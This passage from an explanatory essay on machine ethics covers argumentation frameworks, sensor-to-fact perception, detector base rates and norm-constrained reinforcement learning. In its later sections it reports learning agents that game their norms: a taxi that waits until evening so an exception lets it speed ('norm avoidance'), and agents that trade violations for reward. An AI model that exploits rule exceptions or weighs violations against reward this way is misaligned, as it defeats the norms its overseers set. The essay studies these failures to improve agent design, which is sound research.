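He ranks his own life first, then justice, then her life. R defeats F, so he refuses. She now tells him that he will die if he refuses. This gives him a third argument, T, which promotes his own life and attacks R. Since his life outranks justice, T defeats R. Nothing defeats T, and T defends F, so he accepts {F, T} and hands over the food.

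One new argument has reversed his decision, so he now agrees with an ant who ranks her life above justice and would have fed her from the start. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) studies how far agreement can shift when a value-based framework expands in this way, and finds that the shift is limited under certain constraints.

T has an advantage over search because it needs only one label and one attack, and the map doesn't change. But a designer who completes the map has to decide what happens if the ant gives up his food and is shot anyway. T covers only what happens if he refuses, so he can give up his food without considering whether this will save him. One of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's critical questions asks whether other people's actions could change the outcome, but the ant looks for the answer on his map, which doesn't include shooting.

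He also survives only because she announces the gun. If she says nothing and fires when he refuses, he dies like the others.

### Terms outside the vocabulary

The ant can use an argument about a gun even though his vocabulary has no word for one, because arguments in a VAF have no inner structure. He can store T as a dot with a value and an arrow, without representing guns at all. But then he has to accept the value and the arrow without being able to check them. If the grasshopper told him that refusing her a second helping would also get him killed, the framework would treat that argument the same way.

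He could translate T into his own terms. His states record whether he is alive, so he can represent the claim that refusing leads to his death, but not the reason. If she drops the gun in a river, no proposition in his model changes. T stays in the framework, and he goes on feeding her until somebody gives him an argument against T.

The Jiminy advisor is stricter, because its arguments have to start from known facts and use norms written in a language that all the stakeholders share. In the smart speaker example, Liao and colleagues use ten propositions about matters such as threats, privacy and the manufacturer's registration in Norway, but none about children. If a user wanted to add the norm "if a child is speaking, stop recording", somebody would have to add both of its propositions to the shared language before the advisor could build an argument from it.

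The designer also has to add any new conflicts to the shared list. If nobody lists "stop recording" as conflicting with "collect data without permission", neither argument attacks the other. The advisor could then recommend both and report that there is no dilemma.

### Arguments that are lies

Suppose the grasshopper falsely claims to have a gun. If the ant believes her, he adds T and feeds her, just as he would if she were armed. Bench-Capon suggests that the virtue of truthfulness exists partly to discourage false arguments, so that agents can trust what others tell them. This offers some reassurance among honest agents, but less when one agent is threatening to shoot another.

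He also says that whether to believe her may depend on how trustworthy she is, how likely the claim is in itself and whether any evidence supports it, and may require reasoning about probabilities. A VAF cannot represent any of this. The ant can only include T or leave it out. If he includes it, T defeats the argument from justice whether the chance of a gun is 90% or 1%.

The main decision is therefore how likely a threat has to be before the ant includes it. If 1% is enough, any idle grasshopper can get food all winter by claiming to have a gun, and nobody has much reason to work. But an ant who demands proof may be killed by a grasshopper who really has one.

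Bench-Capon adds that agents may take risks with their own welfare but not with other people's. This seems right, but it suggests that the ant should give way more readily when the grasshopper threatens somebody else. A grasshopper who knew this would threaten the ant's neighbour instead of the ant, even if she had no gun.

Argumentation handles an incomplete model of the world better when someone nearby knows more, tells the truth and speaks up in time. Colleagues often meet these conditions, but they are less likely to hold among strangers on an open network, the setting for which Bench-Capon recommends the method.

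### Harms that raise no alarm

The ant at least knows that he has a decision to make, but a gap in the model can mean that the machine never consults the Jiminy advisor.

In symbols, a situation is morally sensitive if bd(*r*) ⊆ *K* for some regulative or constitutive norm *r*, where bd(*r*) is the set of the norm's conditions and *K* is the set of known facts. The test includes constitutive norms because a new classification might trigger a duty, but excludes permissive norms because they can only remove one. If no norm passes the test, the machine uses its ordinary program to choose an action.

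The test catches every case in which there is a duty under the advisor's norms. Any argument for a duty is a chain of norms, and the first norm in the chain relies only on known facts, so all its conditions are in *K* and the test finds it.

The system can't recognize a duty that nobody wrote down. Suppose a hospital's management system has one norm, which is to sound the alarm if there is smoke. One night the refrigerator that holds the insulin fails. The sensors detect the failure, so "the refrigerator has failed" is in *K*. But no norm has this as a condition, so the situation doesn't count as morally sensitive, and the ordinary program might leave the refrigerator off to save electricity.

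The smart speaker has a norm that always applies, so it consults the advisor every time, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it hears its owner choking, and one of the known facts is that there is no threat to society. The user's norm about privacy applies, and the advisor's own rules rank the user above the law when there is no such threat. The advisor therefore recommends protecting the owner's privacy and complying with the GDPR. Nobody wrote a norm about choking, so the advisor offers no argument for calling an ambulance.

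Liao and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders have to predict the sensitive situations in advance, but reply that this is normal for anything that regulates behaviour. People sometimes realise only afterwards that they acted immorally, and no legislature foresees every danger. Lawyers and courts interpret the law, and legislators amend it when they recognise a new threat. People can similarly amend the advisor's norms offline.

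The comparison is fair for amendment. But a court can also interpret an old law during a case, for instance by deciding that an electric scooter is a vehicle, and the advisor can't do that with a norm about smoke. Courts also hear about gaps in the law because victims complain. When the hospital's system never consults the advisor, there is no recommendation or explanation to review, and staff may discover the spoiled insulin without learning that a missing norm was to blame.

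The designer could reverse the default and treat every fact that no norm mentions as a reason to ask a human. The machine would then report the refrigerator to hospital staff, but it would also report every open window and flickering light. It would still miss any danger for which the shared language has no proposition.

### Exceptions need distinctions

A designer who has foreseen the right kind of situation may still describe it too coarsely to express the right rule. Banning play in summer prevents the disaster of nobody having food. But Bench-Capon thinks a community with a surplus could sometimes allow a sabbatical, in which one member takes a summer off by agreement and makes up for it later. The rule should then forbid play except during a sabbatical.

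The designer can't write this rule on the original map because its states record only who is alive, who has food and what season it is. These are the same whether the grasshopper is idle or on sabbatical, so a rule that forbids an action in a state forbids it in both cases. Bench-Capon concludes that a complete ban is the best rule available with this information.

| What the state records | Best available rule about play |
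|---|---|
| life, food and season | nobody may play |
| also whether she has an agreed year off | nobody may play without an agreement |
| also who worked last summer | nobody may play two summers running, even by agreement |

Each row allows a better rule but requires a larger model of the world. With three levels of food, the original description allows 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, though many never arise. Recording whether there is an agreement doubles this to 144, and recording whether each of them worked last summer raises it to 576.

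The same information matters in winter, when the ant owes food to a grasshopper who took an agreed sabbatical but not to an idle one. Neither grasshopper has food, so the ant can tell them apart only if the state includes some history. If he is to show mercy only once, the state must also record whether he has already forgiven the grasshopper.

Actions can also be too coarse. In *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon imagines a society that feeds people who give up farming for the arts but punishes mere frivolity. If the map has a single action called "play", no norm can treat the two differently. If the designer splits it into art and frivolity, someone has to decide which one the grasshopper's singing is.

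Bench-Capon claims that the ant who argues can handle sabbaticals without changing the map. The grasshopper can tell him about the agreement, and he can accept that playing this summer is neither selfish nor reckless. But if he builds new arguments from the same map in winter, they will not include the agreement, and she will have to persuade him again while she is starving. A grasshopper who never had an agreement could make the same claim, and he would have no record to check it against. An ant who keeps such a record has extended the state description, even if he stores the record outside the map.

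American law shows how hard it is to foresee which distinctions will matter. *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) traces an exception to the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed the police to search a car without a warrant, because a car carrying contraband could leave the jurisdiction before they obtained one. Later cases depended on whether the car was on private land, and whether the police suspected the car or only a piece of luggage inside it. In 1985 the Court decided that a motor home was more like a car than a house, at least while its owner was using it as a vehicle.

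Bench-Capon and Modgil introduce each refinement as a new argument, so exceptions are easy to add without rewriting the original norm. But each exception still needs a term such as "private land" or "luggage". A designer who formalised the rule in 1925 would have needed a proposition for whether the vehicle was also somebody's home.

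## How do sensor readings become morally relevant facts?

A designer who adds the proposition "this vehicle is somebody's home" still has to get the machine to work out when it is true. Cameras and microphones produce long lists of numbers, and no norm has a condition about those. The house that detects a teenager smoking marijuana gets from one to the other in four steps:

1. An air-quality sensor produces a reading.
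2. The house turns the reading into a proposition that is true or false, such as "a child is smoking marijuana".
3. A constitutive norm classifies this as illegal behaviour.
4. A regulative norm says that if there is illegal behaviour, the house should alert the police.

Liao and colleagues (2019) write out the norms for the last two steps, so anyone can read and object to them. They take the second step for granted. If the house misclassifies incense as marijuana, the police may be called even though both norms work as intended.

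### Ten perceptions of a patient

The eldercare robot that learned its principle from ethicists' verdicts starts from ten perceptions, each of which is true or false:

| Perceptions | What the robot has to find out |
|---|---|
| low battery, fully charged | the state of its battery |
| time for a medication reminder | the time and the doctor's orders |
| reminded, engaged, warned | what it has already done |
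| no interaction, persistent immobility | what the patient has been doing, and for how long |
| refused medication, ignored warning | what the patient meant by doing something or doing nothing |

The ten yes-or-no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, though some, such as a battery that is both low and full, should never arise. The robot's decision tree uses the answers to score each action on the seven duties.

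In one example, four perceptions are true: it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has reminded him, he has refused, and the robot's battery is full. Charging the battery then scores 1 for readiness, −1 for minimising harm, −1 for the patient's good and 0 for the other four duties. If the battery is low, charging scores 2 for readiness and its other scores stay the same.

A difference of one point can change how the robot's principle ranks two actions. With a full battery, clause 4 ranks returning to the robot's post above charging. With a low battery, clause 4 still applies, but charging leads by three points on readiness, the minimum for clause 9 to rank it above returning. Liao and colleagues say that when two clauses conflict like this, neither action is preferable to the other. They also say that the low battery leaves all the comparisons unchanged, which seems to be a slip.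 The robot warns the patient in both cases, because warning is preferable to both returning and charging.

Sensors can also contradict each other. Suppose the robot perceives that its battery is low, that it is fully charged, and that it has a fault. Liao and colleagues apply argumentation to these readings before the robot reasons about what to do. They use two rules: if the battery is low, it is not full, and if it is full and has no fault, it is not low. The fault blocks the second rule, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. Without the fault, the low and full readings would defeat each other, producing two extensions.

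Under these rules, a fault is a reason to distrust the reading "full" but not the reading "low". This is probably wise, since a false "low" sends the robot to the charger unnecessarily, while a false "full" could leave it stranded when the patient needs it. But it also builds someone's opinion about which mistake is worse into the rules.

### "Danger", "consent" and "reasonable"

A robot can measure the charge in a battery much more easily than it can establish that a patient has refused medication. The patient might say "later", push the tray away in his sleep, or say no without understanding what the tablets are for.

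Legal theorists call a term open-textured if no definition settles in advance every case it might apply to. "Consent", "danger" and "reasonable" are all open-textured. People agree about the clear cases and argue about new ones as they come up. The robot can't wait for people to settle a new case, because "refused medication" has to be either true or false before it can score any action. The software that assigns this value therefore decides the borderline cases, even if nobody meant it to.

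Context can also change what something counts as. In their paper on the Jiminy advisor, Liao and colleagues borrow an example from Searle, in which a signature counts as a contract on a document that states the terms, but not on a blank sheet of paper. Detecting every signature with a camera would therefore not be enough to establish which ones were binding.

In Liao and colleagues' smart speaker example, much can depend on the term "threat". The example treats "the data reveal a threat" as a brute fact. In a footnote, they say that whether something legally constitutes a threat is really an institutional fact, which people could debate using constitutive norms, and that they simplified this to keep the example short.

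The simplification hides most of the moral disagreement. The speaker reports what it heard if the proposition is true and protects its users' privacy if it is false. Since brute facts prevail over institutional ones, no stakeholder can supply a norm under which what it heard was not a threat.

If somebody in the kitchen shouts "I'll kill him", the classifier has to distinguish a plan to kill from a reaction to a football match. It also needs a standard for how likely the violence must be and for whether danger to one person counts as danger to society. The people who labelled its training recordings and set its alarm threshold have answered these questions, perhaps without noticing, and none of them is a stakeholder in the advisor.

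A designer could expose the dispute again by giving the advisor plainer facts, such as "someone has named a victim" or "someone has mentioned a weapon". The stakeholders could then supply their own norms about what counts as a threat, and the advisor could detect a normative conflict between them. This would help but would not remove the problem, because somebody would still have to decide whether a kitchen knife is a weapon.

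### What traffic rules require a car to recognise

Traffic law should be an easier case, since drivers need precise rules to avoid one another. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites Henry Prakken's 2017 study of the problems Dutch traffic law creates for autonomous vehicles. Prakken found that most of the rules are concrete and that the law usually states which one prevails. For example, temporary signs override permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions override both. Methods for reasoning with ranked rules and exceptions handle such laws well.

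Open-textured terms in traffic law must be interpreted before a machine can apply them to sensor readings. Dutch drivers must keep right "as much as possible" and may not make unnecessary noise. At a yellow light they must stop, unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, needs v²/2a metres to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes about 32 metres, and hard braking at 6 m/s² takes about 16. A car 25 metres from the light therefore has to stop only if hard braking is reasonable, so the engineer interprets the law when choosing the value of a.

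Prakken thinks this may be acceptable because a car needs only a policy that complies with a term, not the term's full meaning. He suggests that governments and manufacturers could agree on standards. He doubts that a car would gain much from arguing about precedents as lawyers do, because it has no opponent to persuade and the Dutch cases are too few and too varied to guide its driving.

Recognising what a detected object is poses a separate difficulty. Dutch drivers may not cut through a funeral procession and must give way to people who walk with difficulty. Prakken quotes a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. It could avoid running over a police officer without recognising that he was ordering it to stop. That car is long out of date, but obeying a police officer's order still requires more than detecting an obstacle.

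Later work on checking traffic rules also depends on perception. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* describes a system by Bhuiyan that applies defeasible rules to overtaking in Queensland. The system needed a separate model of the road to supply the facts for deciding whether overtaking was safe, and Bhuiyan tested it on simulated scenarios that experts then interpreted. The monitor in *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) checks a car's behaviour against traffic law while the car drives, using information from the car's own perception, so it would presumably miss a stop sign violation if the car did not detect the sign.

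*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys programs that reject a planned route if it breaks a rule, including some whose checking logic researchers have proved correct. Such a proof rules out programming errors in the checker, but it can't show that the car ahead was where the sensors placed it. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), a simulated driving agent trained with perfect perception usually finished its task, but it crashed every time at least one of the vehicles in front became invisible to it.

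Engineers can instead start from the law and work out what the car has to see. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) does this for German motorways, because requirements for perception are much less well specified than requirements for driving. It counts an object as relevant if the law might require the car to respond to it under any possibility that has not been ruled out. *Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception* (2022) lets a car plan with an incomplete reading of a road sign and refine it as the car gets closer.

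Driving too cautiously can also be illegal. Prakken describes how California police stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had limited the car's speed for safety. The Dutch rule against causing danger on the road also forbids impeding traffic, so a car that treats every uncertain object as a hazard may violate it.

### Why values can't settle the facts

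Liao and colleagues (2019) distinguish epistemic arguments, which are about what is true, from practical arguments, which use norms to reach conclusions about what to do. Only practical arguments carry values. The teenager's argument that his smoking is medicinal and the observation that it is recreational are both epistemic, so the observation defeats his argument regardless of how anyone ranks health, privacy and autonomy.

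Without this separation, parents who put privacy first could conclude that their son wasn't smoking at all, because then nobody would have to call the police. That would be wishful thinking. (As printed, the definition lets practical arguments attack epistemic ones and not the other way round. This is probably a slip, since it would permit wishful thinking and would stop the teenager's argument from attacking the argument for calling the police, as it does in the example.)

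Classifications are harder to place. Liao and colleagues attach the values of health and legality to the norm that a minor's smoking marijuana counts as illegal behaviour, so they treat the norm as practical. This seems right, because a legislature decides what to make illegal partly based on its values, whereas it can't decide whether there is smoke in the bedroom.

Values can also properly affect how much evidence to require before acting. A faint smell of gas is enough reason to leave the house, but not yet enough to sue the plumber. The probability of a leak is the same in both cases, and only the consequences of being wrong differ.

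### A detector that is 90% accurate

Suppose the smart speaker's threat detector gives the right answer for 90% of real threats and 90% of harmless conversations. One conversation in 1,000 contains a real threat. In 10,000 conversations:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| real threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| harmless | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| all | 1,008 | 8,992 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,008 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. If the advisor treats "there is a threat" as a known fact after every alarm, it recommends reporting a household to the authorities 1,008 times, and 999 of those reports are mistakes, even though its reasoning is valid every time. The detector's accuracy alone would not reveal this, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

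Whether the speaker should report anyway depends on the stakes. If we compare expected harm, reporting is better when p × m > (1 − p) × f, where p is the probability that the threat is real, m is the harm of ignoring a real threat and f is the harm of a false report. Here p = 9/1,008, so m must be more than 111 times as large as f. A planned bombing might be harmful enough to meet this condition, but a teenager smoking marijuana almost certainly isn't.

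Purely qualitative formalisms can represent particular reasons to doubt an alarm. For example, the argument that the voice came from the television can attack the argument that somebody made a threat, and the argument that the television was off can attack the television argument. A designer can also rank one sensor above another. But these formalisms have no good way to represent that threats are rare, because an argument that most alarms are false would attack all 1,008 alarms, including the nine real ones.

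These formalisms can't add up evidence either. If a second detector with the same accuracy makes its errors independently, and both raise an alarm, the probability of a real threat rises to about 7.5%. With three alarms it is 42%, and with four it is 87%, although requiring all four to agree would miss about a third of real threats. In Dung's frameworks, four arguments for the same conclusion are no stronger than one, because an argument that contradicts the conclusion attacks them all.

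In one common version of probabilistic argumentation, each argument has a probability of belonging in the graph. The program works out which arguments are acceptable in each possible graph, then adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which a given argument is acceptable.

Let R be the argument for reporting a threat. Argument V, that the voice came from the television, attacks R and has probability 0.6. Argument W, that the television was off, attacks V and has probability 0.5. If V and W are independent, R survives when V is absent (probability 0.4) or when V and W are both present (probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so its total probability of surviving is 0.7.

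Assuming independence is unrealistic here, because V is much less likely when the television is off. A designer can specify how the probabilities depend on one another, but this requires more data, and ten uncertain arguments already give 1,024 possible graphs. The result is also only the probability that the argument for reporting survives. Somebody still has to decide whether 0.7 is high enough to justify a report, which again means comparing the harm of a false report with the harm of a missed threat.

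### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. In principle it could supply propositions like "the patient is in distress" without a separately trained detector for each one.

The early results were poor. In *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) gave five models 12 artificially generated pictures of domestic scenes and asked what needed attention. One model responded to a picture of a man crouched and crying in the shower by stressing that the bathroom should be kept clean. The best model, LLaVA 34B, matched the most common answer from 14 human annotators 42% of the time, and GPT-4o matched it 33% of the time, though the differences between the five models were not statistically significant.

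Abbo and Belpaeme tested the models in May 2024, and some of the mismatches between models and annotators were not really errors. For a picture of a woman who had slipped in the bathroom, most annotators mentioned only the woman, while most models mentioned concern for her health. The human answers were also a somewhat unreliable standard. For a picture of a dog vomiting on a carpet, five of the 14 annotators gave the "most common" answer.

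Detecting values in text has similar problems. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), also by Abbo and Belpaeme, tests a classifier that labels a sentence as supporting a value, opposing it or neutral. Its accuracy was 82% for conformity but only 51% for security, which is the value a care robot would probably need most. But a score that gives the three labels equal weight was only 0.57 for conformity, so the classifier probably did badly on the less common labels.

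The instructions for the traffic-rule benchmark *DriveCombo* (2026) give the example of a rule that drivers must slow to 30 km/h when fog reduces visibility below 50 metres. A camera has to detect this condition when poor visibility makes detection hardest. *HorusEye* (2026) tests models on images with added fog, smoke and thermal distortion. It reports that BLIP-2, an older model, becomes more likely to describe things that aren't there, and judges it unsuitable for emergencies.

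The most informative study concerns building sites. For *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) made 355 pairs of images, each showing the same worker near an excavator in one image and well clear of it in the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B labelled all of them so. Both are small models, and larger ones may do better.

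Suppose one scene in 100 is dangerous, and Qwen catches every one. In 1,000 scenes, it would raise about 743 alarms, of which ten would be real. InternVL would raise an alarm for every scene with a worker and an excavator, so its alarms wouldn't distinguish dangerous scenes from safe ones.

Zhou found that a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could distinguish near workers from distant ones fairly well. But the presence of a worker affected Qwen's hazard score 2.4 times as much as the worker's distance from the machine, and InternVL's 3.2 times as much. The models seem to have learned that workers and excavators together mean danger, and so to have misclassified the hazard even though they represented the brute fact of the worker's distance roughly correctly.

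This is a good reason to separate locating the worker from judging whether the worker is in danger. A designer could ask the model only where the worker is, then use a written norm to classify a worker within reach of the bucket as in danger. Zhou tried something similar by basing the hazard decision on the position that Qwen had encoded. With the detection rate for real hazards held constant, the share of safe scenes that Qwen classified correctly rose from 36% to 58%, though it still raised false alarms in the other 42%.

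## Can an agent that learns by trial and error be governed this way?

A machine that has identified a worker standing next to an excavator still needs a way to decide what to do. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. Over many attempts, it learns which action in each situation leads to the highest total reward.

An agent that drives a taxi and is rewarded only for fares will learn to speed if speeding earns more. Researchers have used explicit norms to rule out some of the agent's actions, to change the reward it learns from, and to give it reasons that someone teaches it case by case.

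### Removing forbidden actions

In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori proposed the normative supervisor, a program that checks an agent's options before each move. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes how it works:

1. A labelling function turns the current situation into facts, such as where the nearby objects are.
2. The supervisor combines these facts with norms written in defeasible deontic logic. This logic has strict rules, rules with exceptions, and "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but can't establish one.
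3. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them. The agent takes whichever remaining action it expects to earn most.
4. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor scores each by how much of the normative system it violates and leaves only the least bad.

The researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player earns extra points by eating ghosts, and gave it a "vegan" norm that forbade this. In 2022 Neufeld used a miniature version with a 5 × 3 grid, one ghost and 11 food pellets. In this version, the ban on eating ghosts has to be inferred from three norms: Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

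Neufeld also built the norms into training. Whenever the agent does something that the theorem prover finds forbidden, it receives a penalty, which it records separately from its score in the game. Neufeld tried two ways of combining the records. One adds them up, with a weight on the penalties. The other first picks the actions with the smallest expected penalty and then takes the highest-scoring of those. Both produced the same behaviour. These are the results of 1,000 test games after 9,000 training games:

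| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| score only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| score and norms | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| score and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor on its own stopped the agent from eating any ghosts, but the agent then played very badly. It had learned to play when it could eat ghosts, and had no good plan once the supervisor removed that option. Neufeld compares it to a car that is stopped at a gate because the road crosses private land, and has to turn back when it could have taken another route from the start.

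Training with the norms reduced the number of ghosts Pac-Man ate by five-sixths, but he still ate about one every seven games. Adding the supervisor cut this to one ghost in 1,000 games, which he ate by accident when he collided with it just as he swallowed the pellet that makes ghosts edible. A permitted move must therefore nearly always have been available. Using both methods gave the best results.

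Exceptions also affect what the agent learns. When Neufeld added a norm permitting Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, the agents trained with norms got exactly the same results as the agent trained only on the score.

The penalties are cruder than the logic that produces them. Breaking an overridden norm brings no penalty, which seems right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child. But an agent that carelessly gets itself into a conflict between norms also receives no penalty for the norm it then breaks. The problem is worse with contrary-to-duty norms. Once Chisholm's Jones has failed to help his neighbours, he would receive the same penalty whether or not he had told them he was coming, so he would have no reason to learn the better behaviour.

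### Turning a judgement into a reward

AJAR, which Alcaraz, Boissier, Chaput and Leturc introduced in 2023, leaves all the agent's actions available and judges the results. Chaput (2023) explains in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems* that it is designed this way because we can judge an action even if we don't know the correct one.

AJAR has a separate judging agent for each moral value. Each judge has a graph of arguments, some of which count for the learner's behaviour, some against it, and some neither way. After each action, the judge keeps the arguments that apply to the new situation and computes the grounded extension. Alcaraz gives one possible formula for the score:

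score = pros / (pros + cons)

Here "pros" and "cons" are the numbers of accepted arguments for and against. If both are zero, the score is ½. AJAR then combines the judges' scores with the reward for the agent's ordinary task.

Suppose a judge for environmental sustainability scores a generator. If its emissions are low, the only accepted argument is in favour, and the score is 1. If they are high, the score is 0, unless the generator seldom runs. That fact defeats the argument about high emissions but is not an argument in favour, so the score is ½.

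One accepted argument for an action and one against it also give a score of ½. The learner therefore gets the same score for an action that helps the environment in one way and harms it in another as for one that doesn't affect it.

Combining the judges' scores loses more information. An average of ½ could mean that two values are both half satisfied, or that one is fully satisfied and the other not at all. Chaput, whose use case is a smart electricity grid, acknowledges that combining scores hides dilemmas. He proposes keeping a separate reward for each value, letting users set thresholds for the trade-offs they would accept, and asking them what to do when the agent finds a dilemma. To avoid asking too often, the agent could reuse an answer in similar situations, such as when the time is between six and nine and the available energy is within a certain range.

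### Where a filter and a reward go wrong

A taxi taking a passenger to the station can illustrate how the two methods make different mistakes. The taxi earns 80 points for taking the main road and 90 for taking an alley, which is quicker and legal to enter. But the alley is one-way, too narrow to turn round in, and ends at a pedestrian square. Once inside, the taxi must either drive across the square or reverse the wrong way up the alley, and both are forbidden.

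A supervisor that checks one step at a time permits both turns at the junction, and the taxi takes the alley because it yields a higher reward. Every option at the far end breaks a norm, so the supervisor can only pick the less bad one. Alcaraz objects that the normative supervisor may permit a legal action that leads to an unavoidable violation. Switching the supervisor on during training wouldn't help here, because the less bad violation carries no penalty and the alley still yields a reward of 90.

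A penalty does help. If the taxi loses 20 points for each violation, the alley is worth only 70, and the taxi learns to take the main road.

Now suppose the taxi is empty at the start of its shift, and the square is crowded. The taxi could drive across the square instead of going round, and reach the station early enough to earn 30 extra one-point fares. Going round is legal, so the supervisor removes the option of crossing. But a taxi governed by the penalty would drive through the crowd, because it would gain 30 points and lose only 20.

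Raising the penalty to 40 stops this until there are 41 extra fares. Alcaraz points out that if rewards have no upper limit, the agent could still find it worthwhile to violate a norm. AJAR has this problem if its designer adds the scores together. Alcaraz thinks such trade-offs are acceptable in ethics, where compromise is common, but not for norms that an agent is obliged to follow.

### Counting violations separately

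The taxi gets both choices right if it keeps expected violations separate from expected reward and minimises violations first. The alley leads to one violation and the main road to none. Crossing the square is a violation, and going round it is not. Reward matters only when two options lead to equally few violations.

This is Neufeld's second way of combining the records, and it doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. Neufeld also proves that changing the penalty doesn't change which behaviour counts as compliant. But in the version that adds the records, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling its weight, so somebody still has to find a large enough penalty or weight.

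In 2026 Alcaraz combined this type of learner with AJAR and the Jiminy advisor in a system called π-NoCCHIO. Avatars of the stakeholders argue about whether each norm applied to what the agent has just done, not about what it should do next. For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. When a taxi stops there, the taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception, and the law's avatar argues that there was a parking space nearby. The second argument defeats the first, so the norm applies and the stop is recorded as a violation.

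Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10 × 10 grid, where a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a building. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, the taxi committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without one. The experiments compare two versions of π-NoCCHIO with each other, so they don't show whether the avatars' arguments improve on Neufeld's agent.

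The simplest version treats all norms as equally important, so it would choose driving through a crowd over committing two parking offences, because the first counts as only one violation. Alcaraz suggests weighting or ranking the norms. The system also gives up any amount of reward to avoid a small risk of a violation. Alcaraz's other version relaxes this by adding a tolerance. If one action leads to no violations and earns 10 points, and another leads to 0.2 expected violations and earns 15, a tolerance of 0.3 lets the agent choose the second. With a tolerance of 1, the taxi cut across a forbidden stretch of pavement to save time. The tolerance applies separately to each decision, so it doesn't obviously limit the total number of violations.

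Discounting can also make a later violation count less than an immediate one. Alcaraz advises against discounting violations in tasks with a fixed end, but the taxi's discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a violation 60 steps away counts only about 55% as much as an immediate one.

In one variant, an empty taxi loses nothing by waiting. An exception lets it speed if its passenger is late, and a passenger on board in the evening counts as late. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking the passenger up, so that it could speed without breaking a norm. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". A learner that tries millions of moves is more likely than a human driver to find this trick.

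In π-NoCCHIO the avatars argue only during training, so the manufacturer can remove them before selling the machine and keep the stakeholders' arguments private. Investigators could reconnect the avatars after an accident. But the agent can't follow a new norm without further training, though an operator can switch some existing norms on or off. With the supervisor, a new norm takes effect at the next move, though the agent may then play badly.

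Other researchers have the agent plan further ahead. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) expresses obligations in a logic of branching, uncertain futures and searches for high-reward behaviour that meets them. The method doesn't yet handle conflicts between norms. Alcaraz adds that it is unrealistic in a large environment, because the agent has to learn and store where each action leads.

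### Learning reasons from a judge

In all these systems, people write the norms before training starts. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that starts with no moral reasons and learns them from a judge.

Their example is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the river, where they drown if nobody helps. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them into the river.

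At first the robot ignores a drowning person. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person because someone was drowning, and the robot adds the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them" to its set of reasons. It learns in the same way to wait when someone is on the bridge. It then uses Horty's logic to work out its duties and removes any action that doesn't fit them.

Suppose one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge. The robot has not ranked its two reasons, so it picks one at random and waits. The judge again says that it should have rescued the drowning person. The robot already has this rule, so it ranks the rule above the one it acted on.

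This method of learning priorities is rather blunt, because the robot ranks the judge's reason above every reason it acted on, including any that didn't conflict with a rescue. If the judge later says that the robot should have waited, the robot has to rank each reason above the other. Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to future work.

Dargasz built the robot for a 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Three neural networks learned to deliver packages, rescue people and recognise when a move might push someone off the bridge. The judge, a program with fixed rules, gave feedback for 100 episodes. Dargasz compared the robot with an agent that learned from one combined reward, which weighted moral behaviour heavily enough to make it the best policy.

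In 1,000 test runs on a 7 × 7 grid, both agents always delivered the package. Someone fell into the water in 631 of the reason-based robot's runs, and the robot rescued them every time. But its two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and each time it pushed someone off the bridge. The reward-based agent also made every rescue, 874 out of 874, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where a person was going to fall in, and waited there.

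Dargasz defends the reason-based robot by arguing that the judge didn't know how long people take to drown. The reward-based agent had relied on details of the simulation that would not hold at a real river. This is a fair point about priorities, but the reason-based robot's rescue skills also depended on such details. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fell in, the reason-based robot rescued someone in only 99 of 396 runs, and the reward-based agent in 61 of 791. Repairing the reason-based robot took only a new rescue network, while the reward-based agent needed a new weight and complete retraining.

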